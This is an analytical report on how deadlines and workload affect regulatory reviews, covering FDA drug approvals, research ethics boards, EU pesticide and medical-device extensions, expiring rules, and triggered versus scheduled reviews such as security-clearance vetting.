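What happened to the drugs afterwards is disputed. In a sample of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, Carpenter and colleagues compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The pre-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind FDA puts on a label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Odds ratios overstate the difference in risk a little. If 10% of the other drugs got a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 27% of the pre-deadline drugs did.

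The study controlled for the disease, priority status, the company's record and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition, but it could not control for reviewers' doubts about a particular drug. A medicine with worrying trial results is likely to take the full ten months to review and to have problems later, whether or not reviewers hurry.

FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data set contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

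Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), a larger FDA team, used the agency's internal records for *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which covers 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and on the market before the end of 2009. They found no connection between the timing of the review and later warnings or withdrawals. Priority drugs, which get a six-month review, were 3.5 times as likely as others to get a later boxed warning. The team attributed this to the drugs treating more serious conditions, where "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable," as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. The FDA team was assessing its own agency's work, and with only 11 withdrawals in the sample, a few drugs could have changed the result.

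In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017) reported a result between those of the two sides. They followed 222 new medicines approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of almost 12 years. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the others, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 3.05. Their measure was wider than the one FDA's team used. Of their 123 events, 59 were safety communications, which are milder than a boxed warning, and only three were withdrawals. They also found that medicines reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if short reviews were careless. FDA probably approves straightforward drugs quickly, which supports the suspicion that difficult drugs pile up at the deadline for reasons to do with the drugs themselves.

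Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, study surges in drug approvals instead of legal deadlines. Regulators approve many drugs in December, although no rule requires it. December accounts for 15% of American approvals, about twice the share of an average month, and the surge is larger in the paper's European and Asian sample. Approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. Cohen and colleagues think officials are trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

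Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The excess was larger in years when December's share of approvals was higher. A nine-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with 10% more reports per December drug in the United States.

The researchers tested other explanations for the difference. December drugs were no more novel than others, companies did not time their applications to fall due in December, and controlling for how widely Americans used the drugs did not remove the difference. The measure of workload is weaker. Regulators do not publish the dates on which they reject drugs, so Cohen and colleagues could count approvals but not all the applications under review. A high share of approvals in December might mean a heavy workload that month or a slow start to the year. The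 number of reports also does not measure how much the drugs helped patients, and the researchers accept that a laxer review could be an improvement if regulators are normally too cautious.

The drug evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the 2008 headline. Formal and informal deadlines make regulators bunch their approvals, and the bunched approvals may be somewhat worse. It is still unclear how much worse they are and how much of the difference is due to haste.

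FDA's reviewers were also not short of time in the way patent examiners were. A drug approved on the last permitted day had a longer review than one approved in the fourth month. Any harm from the deadline probably comes from cutting short the final steps. Carpenter and colleagues found signs in the records of FDA's outside advisory committees that deadlines curtailed late discussion and the drafting of warnings for doctors.

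The median FDA review fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. But the law's fees also paid for more staff, and researchers disagree about whether time pressure or extra staff mattered more. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, which covers studies up to February 2025, describes two conflicting findings. Carpenter and others calculated in 2003 that every 100 additional staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, and that staffing explained nearly all the gain. Mary Olson found in 2004 that the fee system had cut average review time by 34% on top of any effect of extra resources. If Carpenter's group was right, the FDA sped up reviews by adding staff hours, and the time spent on each drug may not have fallen.

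### Ethics boards and the yearly re-approval

Patent and new drug reviews are first-time decisions, so research ethics boards come much closer to a periodic review mandate. In the United States, a board (formally an institutional review board) must approve a study on human volunteers before it starts. Federal rules dating from the 1970s also required the board to review the study again at least once a year while it ran. Most board members are volunteers with other jobs.

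*Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, drew on interviews and discussions with people from about 75 boards, visits to six large academic medical centres, and attendance at board meetings. It found that yearly reviews were often hurried and superficial. At one two-and-a-half-hour meeting, the board approved several of them in the last 15 minutes, relying on one member and the office staff who had looked at the papers beforehand. The inspector general called this "not at all uncommon" and cited a 1996 warning from Congress's audit office that boards might spend only one or two minutes on each study.

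The agendas make such figures believable. An average meeting at the six centres had 18 new studies, 9 fast-track reviews, 43 changes to existing studies and 21 reports of harm to volunteers, not counting yearly reviews. That is 91 items in 150 minutes, or about 100 seconds each. If members spent seven minutes on each new study, they would have about 20 seconds for each of the other items. Some members had also read files at home, but many left the yearly reports to the staff.

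Workload was part of the cause. New applications at these centres had risen by an average of 42% in five years, but hospitals under financial pressure had not added staff, and doctors found it harder to give unpaid hours to the board. Boards reviewed new studies first because those studies could not start without a decision.

The inspector general's evidence also suggests that more time alone would not have solved the problem. Many members thought the yearly review duplicated the first one and was pointless unless a study was already known to have problems. Some disliked the idea of checking up on colleagues, and one said "we are not watchdogs." Boards rarely visited research sites. In an earlier inquiry into medical device trials, the inspector general had found one device implanted in three times the approved number of patients, and a study that continued for six weeks after the board had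 suspended it. A volunteer would probably not have discovered either problem by spending an extra hour on the researcher's own annual report.

Other people did have useful information. Many large trials had a safety monitoring committee, whose experts analysed the results as they came in. Trials that the National Cancer Institute funded through its network of research groups also had an on-site audit at least every three years. The committees and auditors reported to sponsors and researchers, not to the ethics boards, so the boards had to carry out their legally required repeat reviews without the information that would have made them worthwhile.

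In 1995 the federal office in charge tried to enforce the schedule by reminding boards that yearly reviews had to be "substantive and meaningful" and take place within a year of the last one. Boards then paid more attention to the reviews, but according to the inspector general, most of the extra attention went into meeting the procedural requirements.

The inspector general relied on what people said and what its staff saw, mostly at large hospitals where the pressure was greatest. It did not compare decisions made with more and less time, as Frakes and Wasserman did, and it did not audit individual boards. It did not claim that abuse was widespread.

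Later federal enforcement suggests the same. *Common compliance problems* (2004) reports that the federal office overseeing human research issued 1,120 citations to 155 institutions between October 1998 and June 2002, and that 1,014 of them concerned the ethics boards. Officials treated missed and inadequate yearly reviews as separate faults. They mostly wrote to institutions where they already suspected trouble, so the count cannot show how common the faults were elsewhere.

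In 2017 HHS and other federal departments revised their shared rule on human research, and most of the changes took effect in January 2019. Boards no longer have to repeat their review every year for studies that qualify for the fast-track procedure, which are mostly minimal-risk studies such as surveys or the collection of small blood samples. The yearly review also ends for riskier studies once the researchers are only analysing data or collecting follow-up results from patients' routine care. A board can keep the yearly review for any of these studies, but it has to record why. Researchers must still ask before changing a study and report unexpected problems. The revision did not change FDA's separate regulations on drug and device trials.

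This reform fits the overload view, since it removes the reviews least likely to find anything and leaves members more time for the rest. It is unknown whether they used the time that way. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO, Congress's audit office, called for action to examine how effective the boards are. The inspector general had found 25 years earlier that federal oversight gave little basis for judging this. Without a measure of effectiveness, nobody can say whether or how dropping the yearly review has affected volunteers' safety.

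### Second looks

A repeat review may need less time than the first because the reviewers know the product and the company has years of experience with it. FDA decisions on new uses for medicines already on sale give a rough idea of the time saved. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* found a median of six months for 146 such approvals between 2017 and 2019, compared with 9.9 months for new medicines. These figures measure calendar time rather than hours of work, and a new use is a narrower question than whether a drug should stay on the market. Still, an office that spends 300 hours on a renewal and 600 on a first approval is not necessarily reviewing the renewal less carefully.

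The patent study suggests that time pressure would lead to more renewals without changes in many scheduled reviews. Examiners who ran out of hours fell back on granting patents, which required no argument from them. The equivalent in many scheduled reviews is to leave things as they are. Finding no problem takes less work than restricting a pesticide or closing a licensing board, which requires a case that can survive objections. The harm would be greatest where problems are hard to find. Where the company bears the burden of proof, a rushed reviewer could in theory refuse renewal instead, but a refusal brings immediate protests, while the harm from a bad renewal may take years to appear. Cohen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why hurried drug regulators approve more drugs instead of rejecting more.

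At periodic review, ethics board members had already approved the study once and expected to approve it again, so they left the second review to staff. Adding staff would help an office whose reviewers want to examine the files but cannot, though it would help less where reviewers see no reason to.

Research on recurring reviews has mostly measured how many there are. European medicines regulators, for instance, assess regular safety reports from manufacturers on drugs already in use. *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* modelled what would happen if the regulators extended the interval to five years for 733 substances that had been on cycles of two to four years. The median load would fall to 772 assessments a year, though reports postponed from earlier years would still add between 100 and 300 a year from 2030 to 2033 if regulators did nothing to spread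 them out. A regulator could use the model to work out how many assessors to hire, but not whether an assessor with 20 reports misses a side effect that one with ten would have caught.

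## What happens when the deadline passes

Some reviewers cannot finish on time even if they hurry. Who bears the burden then depends on the default, which is the legal consequence of an unfinished review. If the product stays on sale, the public bears the risk that something is wrong with it. If the approval expires, the company loses its sales and its customers lose the product, even when the delay was the reviewers' fault. The default also influences which work an overloaded office puts off.

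### Which files wait

At EPA, nothing happens automatically when a scheduled pesticide review is late, while a new application has a short legal deadline and an applicant who will complain. A manager with one spare toxicologist therefore has good reason to assign that person to the new application and leave the scheduled review for later.

European rules have the opposite effect. If an approval expired, farmers who depend on the substance would notice at once. If the assessment of a new substance is late, only the applicant is sure to notice, because farmers have never used the product. Under this default, one would expect renewals to take experts away from new substances, as the European Commission complains they do.

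Suppose two offices can each finish ten files a year, and each receives eight scheduled reviews and six new applications. The first office, where late reviews have no consequence, finishes all six applications and four of the reviews, leaving four old products that nobody has checked again. The second, where approvals expire if reviews are late, finishes all eight reviews and two of the applications, leaving four new products that nobody can buy. Both offices are four files behind, but someone who counted only overdue reviews would conclude that the second had enough staff.

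This comparison oversimplifies the European case. The Commission extends EU pesticide approvals when reviewers are late, so approvals rarely lapse for that reason. If national authorities know that an extension will come, the expiry date puts less pressure on them than the Commission's argument implies. Renewals may still crowd out new substances, because they arrive in large numbers and manufacturers pay fees for them, but fear of a lapse cannot be the whole reason.

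### How extensions became routine

Article 17 of the 2009 pesticide regulation requires the Commission to postpone an approval's expiry "for a period sufficient to examine the application" when reasons beyond the applicant's control make it likely that the approval will expire before a decision on renewal. The rule protects a company that applied on time from losing its product because of someone else's delay.

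Delays were normal. PAN Europe complained in 2018 that the Commission was using an exception as its standard procedure. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 687/2018/TE* (2019) cites the Commission's own figures, which show that rapporteurs missed their 12-month limit for draft assessments in 90% of cases. The Commission, which had to write the next report, missed its six-month limit in a quarter of cases. It did not want to take governments to court over their delays because the proceedings could use up more of the governments' scarce resources.

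The Ombudsman found no maladministration. The word "shall" in Article 17 left the Commission no choice but to extend approvals, even for substances suspected of causing cancer. But she thought extending them so often was hard to reconcile with the law's aim of a high level of protection.

Workload was sometimes the stated reason for extending approvals. In 2017 the European Commission cited the time and resources needed to assess the many substances whose approvals would expire between 2019 and 2021. In June 2018 it extended 42 approvals in a single regulation, and in May 2023 it extended 16 of those again.

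One of the 16 was boscalid, a fungicide first approved for ten years until July 2018. The manufacturer applied for renewal in June 2015, in time for the three-year procedure. The rapporteur, Slovakia, published its draft assessment in November 2018, after the original approval was due to end. EFSA then asked the company for more information on 122 points. The company replied within weeks, but EFSA had still not reached a conclusion by early 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission extended the approval by one year five times, and then by almost three years.

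### The rulings of November 2025

Three environmental groups asked the Commission to reconsider extensions of boscalid, glyphosate and dimoxystrobin, another fungicide. The Commission refused, and the groups sued. On 19 November 2025 the General Court, which hears challenges to decisions by EU institutions, ruled for all three groups. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), a press release on the judgments, lists five extensions for boscalid, six for dimoxystrobin and four for glyphosate. The EU eventually refused to renew dimoxystrobin, so its extensions kept on sale a substance that failed its review.

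In *Pollinis France v European Commission* (2025), the boscalid case, the General Court held that extending an approval has the same effect as granting a new one. The Commission may therefore grant an extension only as a temporary exception, after examining the individual case, and only for the time needed to finish the review. Extensions together may not keep a substance on the market for much longer than its first approval did, because the renewal system would then have no practical effect.

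The Commission had broken these rules in several ways:

- In 2022 it gave 50 substances the same one-year extension without explaining why a year suited each of them.
- It preferred short extensions that it could repeat, where the law called for one period based on the steps still to come.
- It treated earlier extensions as irrelevant and argued that there was no limit on their number.
- It did not examine whether the manufacturer had contributed to the delay. It regarded a late report by the rapporteur as enough to clear the company.

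The last point could matter most to companies. According to the court, a manufacturer that met every deadline may still have caused the delay, for example by sending poor data that led to long rounds of questions. In the boscalid case, the Commission had dismissed this possibility as speculation.

The court annulled the Commission's refusals to reconsider, but the annulment did not take any of the substances off the market. The Commission had described the missed deadlines as a systemic problem that could not make an extension unlawful. The court answered that judging each extension in isolation would make that problem worse. It could not, however, order governments to hire reviewers.

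### Longer extensions after the rulings

Three months later the Commission extended 29 more approvals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/372* (2026) sets the length by the stage each review had reached:

| Stage of the review | Substances | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Rapporteur still working on its assessment | 12 | 42 months |
| EFSA still working on its conclusions | 13 | 19½ to 23½ months |
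| Governments still to vote | 4 | 12 months |

The average extension is about 29 months, more than twice what the 50 substances received in 2022. The judgment required extensions to match the remaining work, so the substances whose reviews were furthest behind got the longest ones. In May 2018, the rapporteur for pyridaben, which kills mites and insects, accepted the company's application as complete enough to assess. The limit for that stage is 12 months, but the rapporteur had not finished the assessment by February 2026. Pyridaben's approval was first due to end in April 2021 and now runs to January 2030.

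Boscalid received another 23½ months and can stay on sale until 31 March 2028. By then its extensions will total nine years and eight months, just short of its original ten-year approval. The Commission can end any of these approvals early if it decides against renewal.

The regulation notes that companies answered EFSA's requests for information within the deadline, apart from one answer that was still pending. It then states, in one sentence covering all 29 substances, that the reasons for the delays were beyond the applicants' control. In its letter to the Commission, *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), the campaign group PAN Europe acknowledged that the Commission now justified extensions case by case but saw the same systematic pattern. It named deltamethrin and chlorotoluron, whose approval periods had more than doubled through repeated extensions.

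The rulings therefore made the Commission give better reasons for waiting. They could shorten the waits only if the Commission began refusing extensions to companies whose poor applications had caused the delay, and in February 2026 it refused none of the 29.

### Medical devices and the certificates of 2024

All but the simplest medical devices need a certificate, valid for up to five years, from a private certifier known as a notified body. As certificates neared expiry, hospitals risked losing devices they could not easily replace.

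In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules, partly because a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Manufacturers had to obtain new certificates based on fuller clinical evidence, and the notified bodies had to qualify again before they could issue them. The new rules applied from May 2021, and certificates issued under the old ones would expire by 26 May 2024.

In October 2022, the Commission counted 22,793 old certificates that were still valid, of which 17,095 would expire in the first five months of 2024. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, less than a third of the 22,793 they needed to replace. By early 2023, 36 firms had qualified as notified bodies under the new rules, and another 26 applications were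 pending. Replacing all the old certificates at that pace would take until December 2027, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo (2023).

Manufacturers were partly to blame, since many had not applied or were not ready for the new requirements. But a manufacturer that had applied on time could still have lost its certificate because no notified body was available. In *Transitional periods for the MDR and IVDR*, the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) described the old deadlines as unachievable and said many devices had risked disappearing from the market.

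In March 2023, the EU adopted Regulation 2023/607, which extended old medical device certificates until the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and most implants in the next class down, and until the end of 2028 for most others. It also revived some certificates that had already expired. Mondaq's *Extension to EU MDR transition periods finalised* explains that the regulation also removed the date by which distributors had to sell their remaining stock.

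These extensions had conditions, unlike most of those for pesticides. The manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024. The manufacturer could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device could not pose an unacceptable risk. A company that did nothing still lost its certificate in 2024. The EU thus kept the deadline for the step that manufacturers controlled and postponed the one for the step that depended on the notified bodies.

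Patients kept their supply of devices, but for up to four and a half more years that supply included devices that had passed only the older checks. Companies that had paid early for a new certificate had to compete with others selling on an old one. The EU also extended the transition for diagnostic tests, in 2022 and again in 2024. Old certificates for tests can now run to the end of 2027, and some lower-risk tests that never needed a certificate can stay on sale under the old rules until the end of 2029.

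Five-year certificates would also strain notified bodies after the transition. If 22,793 certificates came up for renewal every five years, notified bodies would have about 4,560 to renew each year. The forecast of 7,000 certificates by May 2024 implied they would issue about 3,200 a year. A renewal should take less time than a first assessment under new rules, and the number of notified bodies was growing, so the gap would shrink. Even so, renewals could take up much of the capacity needed for new devices.

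In December 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the five-year limit. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews while the certificate remained valid, with the effort proportionate to the device's risk. Reviews would still be scheduled, though more loosely, but a certificate would no longer end just because its reviewer was late. Device reviews would be more like EPA's pesticide reviews, and notified bodies would have less reason to put them ahead of new applications.

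The proposal is not yet law. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text but made some changes. In September 2026 the consultant Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the chance to influence the proposal would end that autumn.

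### Rules that expire in bulk

Some governments have tried to force neglected reviews by making rules expire. A 1980 American law requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that weigh heavily on small businesses, but a rule stays in force if they do not. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it had often failed to carry out these reviews. In January 2021, on the last full day of President Trump's first term, it published a rule under which most HHS regulations would expire if the department did not assess them in time, generally every ten years. The first deadline for older regulations would come after about five years.

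In its November 2020 proposal, HHS estimated that about 12,400 regulations were more than ten years old, counting each section of the federal code separately, and that the work would cost nearly $26 million over ten years. Even if HHS had spent all of that on the 12,400, it would have come to about $2,100 each. Florida's sunset reviews cost nearly $10,000 per statute around 1980, not adjusted for inflation, though a statute covers more than a section of the code.

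Health groups, local governments and tribal organisations objected that rules on food, medicines and health insurance for poor families could expire because an official missed a deadline. They also argued that the reviews would take staff from the response to Covid-19. Several of them sued in March 2021. The new administration postponed the rule before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022, after concluding that the original estimates understated the burden. No regulation expired under it, and HHS went back to being required to review its regulations with no penalty for doing so late.

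After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept thousands of EU rules in its own law. A bill introduced in September 2022 would have ended most of them on 31 December 2023 unless ministers acted to keep or replace them, though it allowed a later date for some. The government first counted about 2,400 pieces of law, but the total rose to over 3,700 by January 2023 and about 4,800 by May. Officials would have had to decide on about 320 a month to deal with them all in the 15 months between the bill's introduction and the deadline. They also risked letting a law lapse because nobody had found it.

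In May 2023 Kemi Badenoch, the business and trade secretary, dropped the automatic expiry. She told Parliament that the programme had become more about preserving EU laws to avoid legal risk than about reforming them. The final act instead listed about 600 laws to be revoked, roughly one in eight of those then identified. Many of the 600 were already obsolete. All the other laws stayed in force unless ministers chose to change them.

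President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order telling several agencies to give their existing energy rules an expiry date one year ahead. An agency could postpone the date as often as it liked, by up to five years each time, after asking the public about the rule's costs and benefits. The agencies had until 30 September 2025 to put these dates in place. At the start of October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity markets and gas pipelines, issued a rule that attached such dates to selected regulations and left most of its rulebook alone. It would have to withdraw the rule if it received serious objections. The commission kept control of the number of reviews by choosing which regulations could expire.

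### Does the threat of expiry improve reviews?

In most of these cases, the authorities moved the date or cancelled the expiry rather than let useful things lapse. This evidence is skewed, because the failures involved hundreds or thousands of items at once. Texas, with about 22 bodies to review every two years and a permanent staff, has kept expiry for decades and uses it to pass reforms. Its lawmakers can also let a small licensing board close without much harm.

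The threat of expiry is credible only if somebody would accept the loss. No European health minister was going to withdraw thousands of devices from hospitals, so notified bodies and manufacturers could reasonably expect an extension. When the threat covers everything, officials first look for ways to keep whatever might matter. If Badenoch's account is right, this took up the time British officials could have spent improving the laws. None of these cases includes a comparison of reviews with and without an expiry date, so they don't test the claim that expiry makes reviewers more careful.

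Expiry has a clearer effect on the people who need the approval. A company facing a date must apply, gather evidence or give up the product. The device extension ended the certificates of companies that had not applied, without penalizing companies for the notified bodies' queue. Article 17 of the pesticide law has a similar condition, which the Commission has had to check since the 2025 rulings. This means working out who caused the delay in each late file, which adds work for offices that are already behind.

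## Would targeted reviews catch what scheduled reviews catch?

An office that reviewed only the products that raised concerns would have far fewer deadlines to meet. The European Commission's pesticide proposal would replace most scheduled renewals with triggered reviews. This change is safe only if triggered reviews find most of the problems that renewals have found. The EU's record gives some evidence on this, and the United States has already made a similar switch for security clearances.

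### What EU renewals removed

PAN Europe credits the renewal system with removing 54 active substances since 2011 because of risks to health or the environment. Some of these were candidates for substitution, which would keep an end date under the Commission's proposal. The others matter more here because, without a renewal date, somebody would have had to decide to review them.

PAN Europe gives two figures for this second group in the same document. The main text, from June 2026, gives 31. An annexed position paper from January gives 35, which together with 19 candidates for substitution makes 54 substances. The better figure is 35, because 31 would require 23 candidates to reach that total, and nothing in the document supports that. However, PAN Europe notes that the EU banned one of the 35 through a triggered review. That leaves 53 substances removed through renewal, 34 of which were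 not candidates.

Other researchers count more removals, with the University of Duisburg-Essen (2026) reporting 59 substances that failed to win renewal on health or environmental grounds. The scientists came from 27 research institutions, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Researchers see risks with new pesticide legislation*. They published their case in *Science*, and the Ecologic Institute's *EU Omnibus Proposal Increases Pesticide Risks* (2026) summarises the article. PAN Europe was still using its January total in June, which may explain part of the gap, but neither side explains all of it. The main result holds despite the gap, because even if all the extra substances were candidates for substitution, more than half of the removals would still have involved substances outside that group.

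Someone may still have suspected these substances. The EU lists a substance as a candidate if, for example, its safe daily dose is very low, or if it meets two of the criteria for persistence, build-up in living things and toxicity. Marchand, of a French institute for organic farming, explains that hormone disruption and some cancer risks also count. The list reflects what reviewers knew at the last assessment, so a substance that nobody has tested for hormone effects cannot qualify on that ground.

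The weedkiller flufenacet was on the list for other reasons. According to PAN Europe (2025), it had been in use for more than 20 years before new data showed that it disrupts hormones. The renewal review caught the problem, but very late. The EU had approved flufenacet for ten years in 2004 and did not refuse to renew it until May 2025.

One of the proposed triggers might have worked faster. When new approval criteria start to apply, the Commission would have three years to name the substances that need a full review because of them. The EU adopted its criteria for hormone disruptors in 2018, so the Commission would have had to name the affected substances by about 2021, though it could still have decided how long the reviews would take.

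### The record of Article 21

Article 21 of the pesticide regulation already lets the Commission review an approval whenever new evidence suggests that a substance no longer meets the criteria, and the Commission must take requests from member states into account. Only one of PAN Europe's 54 removals resulted from such a review. That count may understate what triggered reviews would catch, because the Commission had less reason to open a separate review when a renewal was already coming.

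Counting removals also leaves out restrictions. In 2013, after a triggered review, the EU restricted three neonicotinoids, which are insecticides that harm bees. It banned their outdoor use in 2018, and the Court of Justice upheld the 2013 restrictions in May 2021. PAN Europe lists neonicotinoids among the successes of the renewal system, although triggered reviews had ended most uses of these three before their approvals lapsed. It also mentions sulfoxaflor, another insecticide toxic to bees, which the EU restricted soon after approving it. These cases show that the EU can act between renewals when the evidence is public and the harm is well known.

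The complaints concern requests that did not lead to a review. Since 2020, researchers had sent the Commission new studies on the insecticide flupyradifurone and asked for a reassessment, which had not begun by April 2026. In July and October 2025, three member states requested reviews of six active substances in the PFAS group, often called "forever chemicals". A Danish study had shown that the six break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which reaches groundwater. The Commission answered that a review would have "limited value" at that stage. PAN Europe adds that the review of acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid still in use, was very slow.

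Critics of the proposal chose these examples to make a point. The examples do not include a count of all requests and their outcomes, so the rate of refusal is unknown. Douhaire and Haug-Jurgan (2026), in *The Lawfulness of the Planned Amendments*, a legal opinion for seven environmental and consumer groups, found only a few instances in the case law where the Commission had used Article 21. When environmental groups asked for reviews, the Commission claimed very broad discretion to refuse.

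In about 15 years, renewals removed 34 substances that were not candidates, or a little over two a year. To match that with triggered reviews, the Commission would need to open and finish roughly four or five a year, even if half of them ended in removal, which would be a high success rate. It would have more experts available once most renewals stopped, but nothing in its record so far suggests that it would use triggered reviews this often.

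### The assessment for the Dutch parliament

The Dutch parliament asked three scientists to assess the proposal because the Commission had published no impact assessment. Vijver, van den Brink and Alblas concluded in *Vereenvoudigingspakket voedsel- en dierveiligheid (toegespitst op gewasbeschermingsmiddelen)* (20 April 2026) that the proposal would not simplify the rules, reduce paperwork or speed up approvals.

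The scientists' main objection to triggered reviews was that the proposal lacked detail. It set no criteria for starting a review, did not say where a water authority or a doctor should report a concern, and did not name anyone who would have to act on one. Deciding which substances deserve a review could itself take a lot of expert time, because companies, governments and campaigners would all argue over the choice. The scientists therefore doubted that the change would reduce the workload.

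They also thought that pre-approval tests miss too much. Laboratory studies often underestimate effects on the nervous and immune systems, and they cannot reproduce years of low exposure in a real ecosystem. Regulators first regarded neonicotinoids as an improvement because they were less poisonous to mammals and farmers could coat seeds with them instead of spraying. Later research found that the chemicals persist in soil and water and get into nectar and pollen.

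Ending renewals could also slow innovation. A new substance has to meet the latest criteria, which are usually stricter, while an old one would stay on sale under the criteria of its last assessment. A safer new substance might then be rejected under criteria that its older competitor never had to meet. The Commission's overload argument implies the opposite, that ending renewals would help innovation.

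The scientists recommended keeping periodic review for every substance, with faster and more specialised procedures for clearly defined groups such as biological pesticides. They reasoned from the text and past cases, and did not estimate how many problems each system would catch. Vijver has since taken a public position. According to Økologisk Nu, she wrote the September letter from 573 experts to the European Parliament.

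The Commission has no estimate either. Agence Europe (2026) relayed PAN Europe's account of a hearing in the Dutch parliament on 26 March, where Commission director Klaus Berend faced questions about whether the reform would keep the same level of protection. PAN Europe quoted him as replying, "How can I prove something that isn't there?"

### How American security clearances made the switch

The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret security clearances every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. In 2012 it adopted a standard that would have put Secret clearances on a five-year cycle too. Defense Department officials estimated that more frequent reinvestigations would cost $1.8 billion from 2018 to 2022. They told GAO in 2017 that they saw no alternative to replacing some reinvestigations with automated checks.

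By spring 2018 the backlog had reached about 725,000 cases, including first investigations. GAO had added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programmes that January. The Defense Department then enrolled its clearance holders, more than three million people, in continuous vetting, and finished enrolling them in October 2021. Computers search criminal, credit, terrorism and travel records and send an alert when something turns up. An analyst checks whether the alert concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue, and may then ask for an investigation.

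The backlog fell to roughly 200,000 in about two years, partly because of automation. The government also hired investigators, grouped interviews by location, and put off reinvestigating people whose updated forms raised no concerns. Ending most reinvestigations did not clear the queue for good, because first investigations still needed people to do them. By 2024 pending cases had climbed back above 250,000.

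The gain in speed is clearer. If a clearance holder is arrested at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the next reinvestigation is on average five years away. In a five-year cycle, the average is two and a half years. An automated check can report the arrest within days. The Defense Department often cites the case of an employee wanted for attempted murder, whose next reinvestigation was five and a half years away when the alert came.

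A well-known failure of the old system supports the change. Aaron Alexis received a Secret clearance in 2008. Police arrested him more than once, and in August 2013 he told officers in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices. The next month he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. His ten-year reinvestigation was not due until 2018.

Automated checks can find only what someone has recorded in a database. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, was arrested in April 2023 for posting classified documents online. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had known of up to four suspicious incidents and had not reported them as they should have. A reinvestigator who interviewed his colleagues might have heard about these incidents, but Teixeira had held his Top Secret clearance only since 2021, so a five-year reinvestigation would have come too late.

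GAO's criticisms were mostly about management. In 2017 it found that the government had no adequate plan for measuring how well the automated checks worked. In 2023 it reported that the Defense Department lacked a reliable schedule or cost estimate for the computer system meant to support the new process. The system was due in 2019, and the department had already spent more than half a billion dollars on it. Clearances were still on GAO's high-risk list in 2025. The new process finds arrests and debts sooner, but it is much less certain whether it misses problems an investigator would have found by talking to people.

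The switch was also incomplete. Clearance holders must still fill out the long background questionnaire every five years, which gives the government information only they can supply.

### Why triggers miss problems

The clearance system uses records that are kept for other purposes, such as police records of arrests and bank reports of unpaid debts. Nobody routinely records whether a fungicide affects the hormones of fish, so a government that wants to know has to pay for a study or order one.

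A triggered review can find a problem only if evidence of it exists, somebody reports that evidence, and the authority agrees to open a review. If each of these happened 80% of the time, which is an invented but generous figure, all three would happen about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and about half of the problems would never reach a reviewer. A scheduled review avoids all three steps, though the reviewer may still overlook the problem.

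Douhaire and Haug-Jurgan argue of the EU proposal that if companies no longer had to submit studies for renewals, there would be far fewer new data and regulators would depend on independent research. The Dutch scientists pointed out that university researchers may find a risk by chance, but monitoring pesticides is not their job.

The authority decides what is enough to open a review. Douhaire and Haug-Jurgan note that the Commission would have to select substances for full renewal "periodically", which could mean every year or every 20 years. It would have to take safety concerns and new knowledge into account, but it only "may" consider requests from member states. For a narrower reassessment, the Commission would not have to act at all. Representatives of national ministries would also vote on which substances to review, so a government whose farmers depend on a product could try to keep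 it off the list.

Triggered reviews also arrive unevenly. The Dutch government warned that the proposal could make the workload of its pesticide authority, the Ctgb, fluctuate, making it harder to keep a stable team of specialists. A new scientific finding about one group of chemicals could start a dozen reviews at once, and an office that had cut staff in a quiet period would build up a new backlog.

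Lawmakers can correct some of these faults by requiring the authority to answer every request by a set date and give reasons, and by making companies supply monitoring data between reviews. The Netherlands asked for a European signalling system that would collect scientific studies and monitoring results in one place. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur* (2026), the Dutch agriculture ministry told parliament in June that the Council's compromise text did not include one. The Ctgb judged that without such safeguards the text did not guarantee the existing level of protection. The government still intended to vote for opening talks with the European Parliament, because it expected to have less influence if it refused.

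### Tiers and random checks

Most working systems combine triggers with some kind of schedule. American ethics boards dropped yearly reviews for many studies but kept them for riskier ones. The Commission's plan for medical devices would stop certificates from expiring but keep periodic reviews. The Council's position on pesticides would give low-risk substances unlimited approvals and most others longer terms, but keep the most hazardous on terms of five or seven years.

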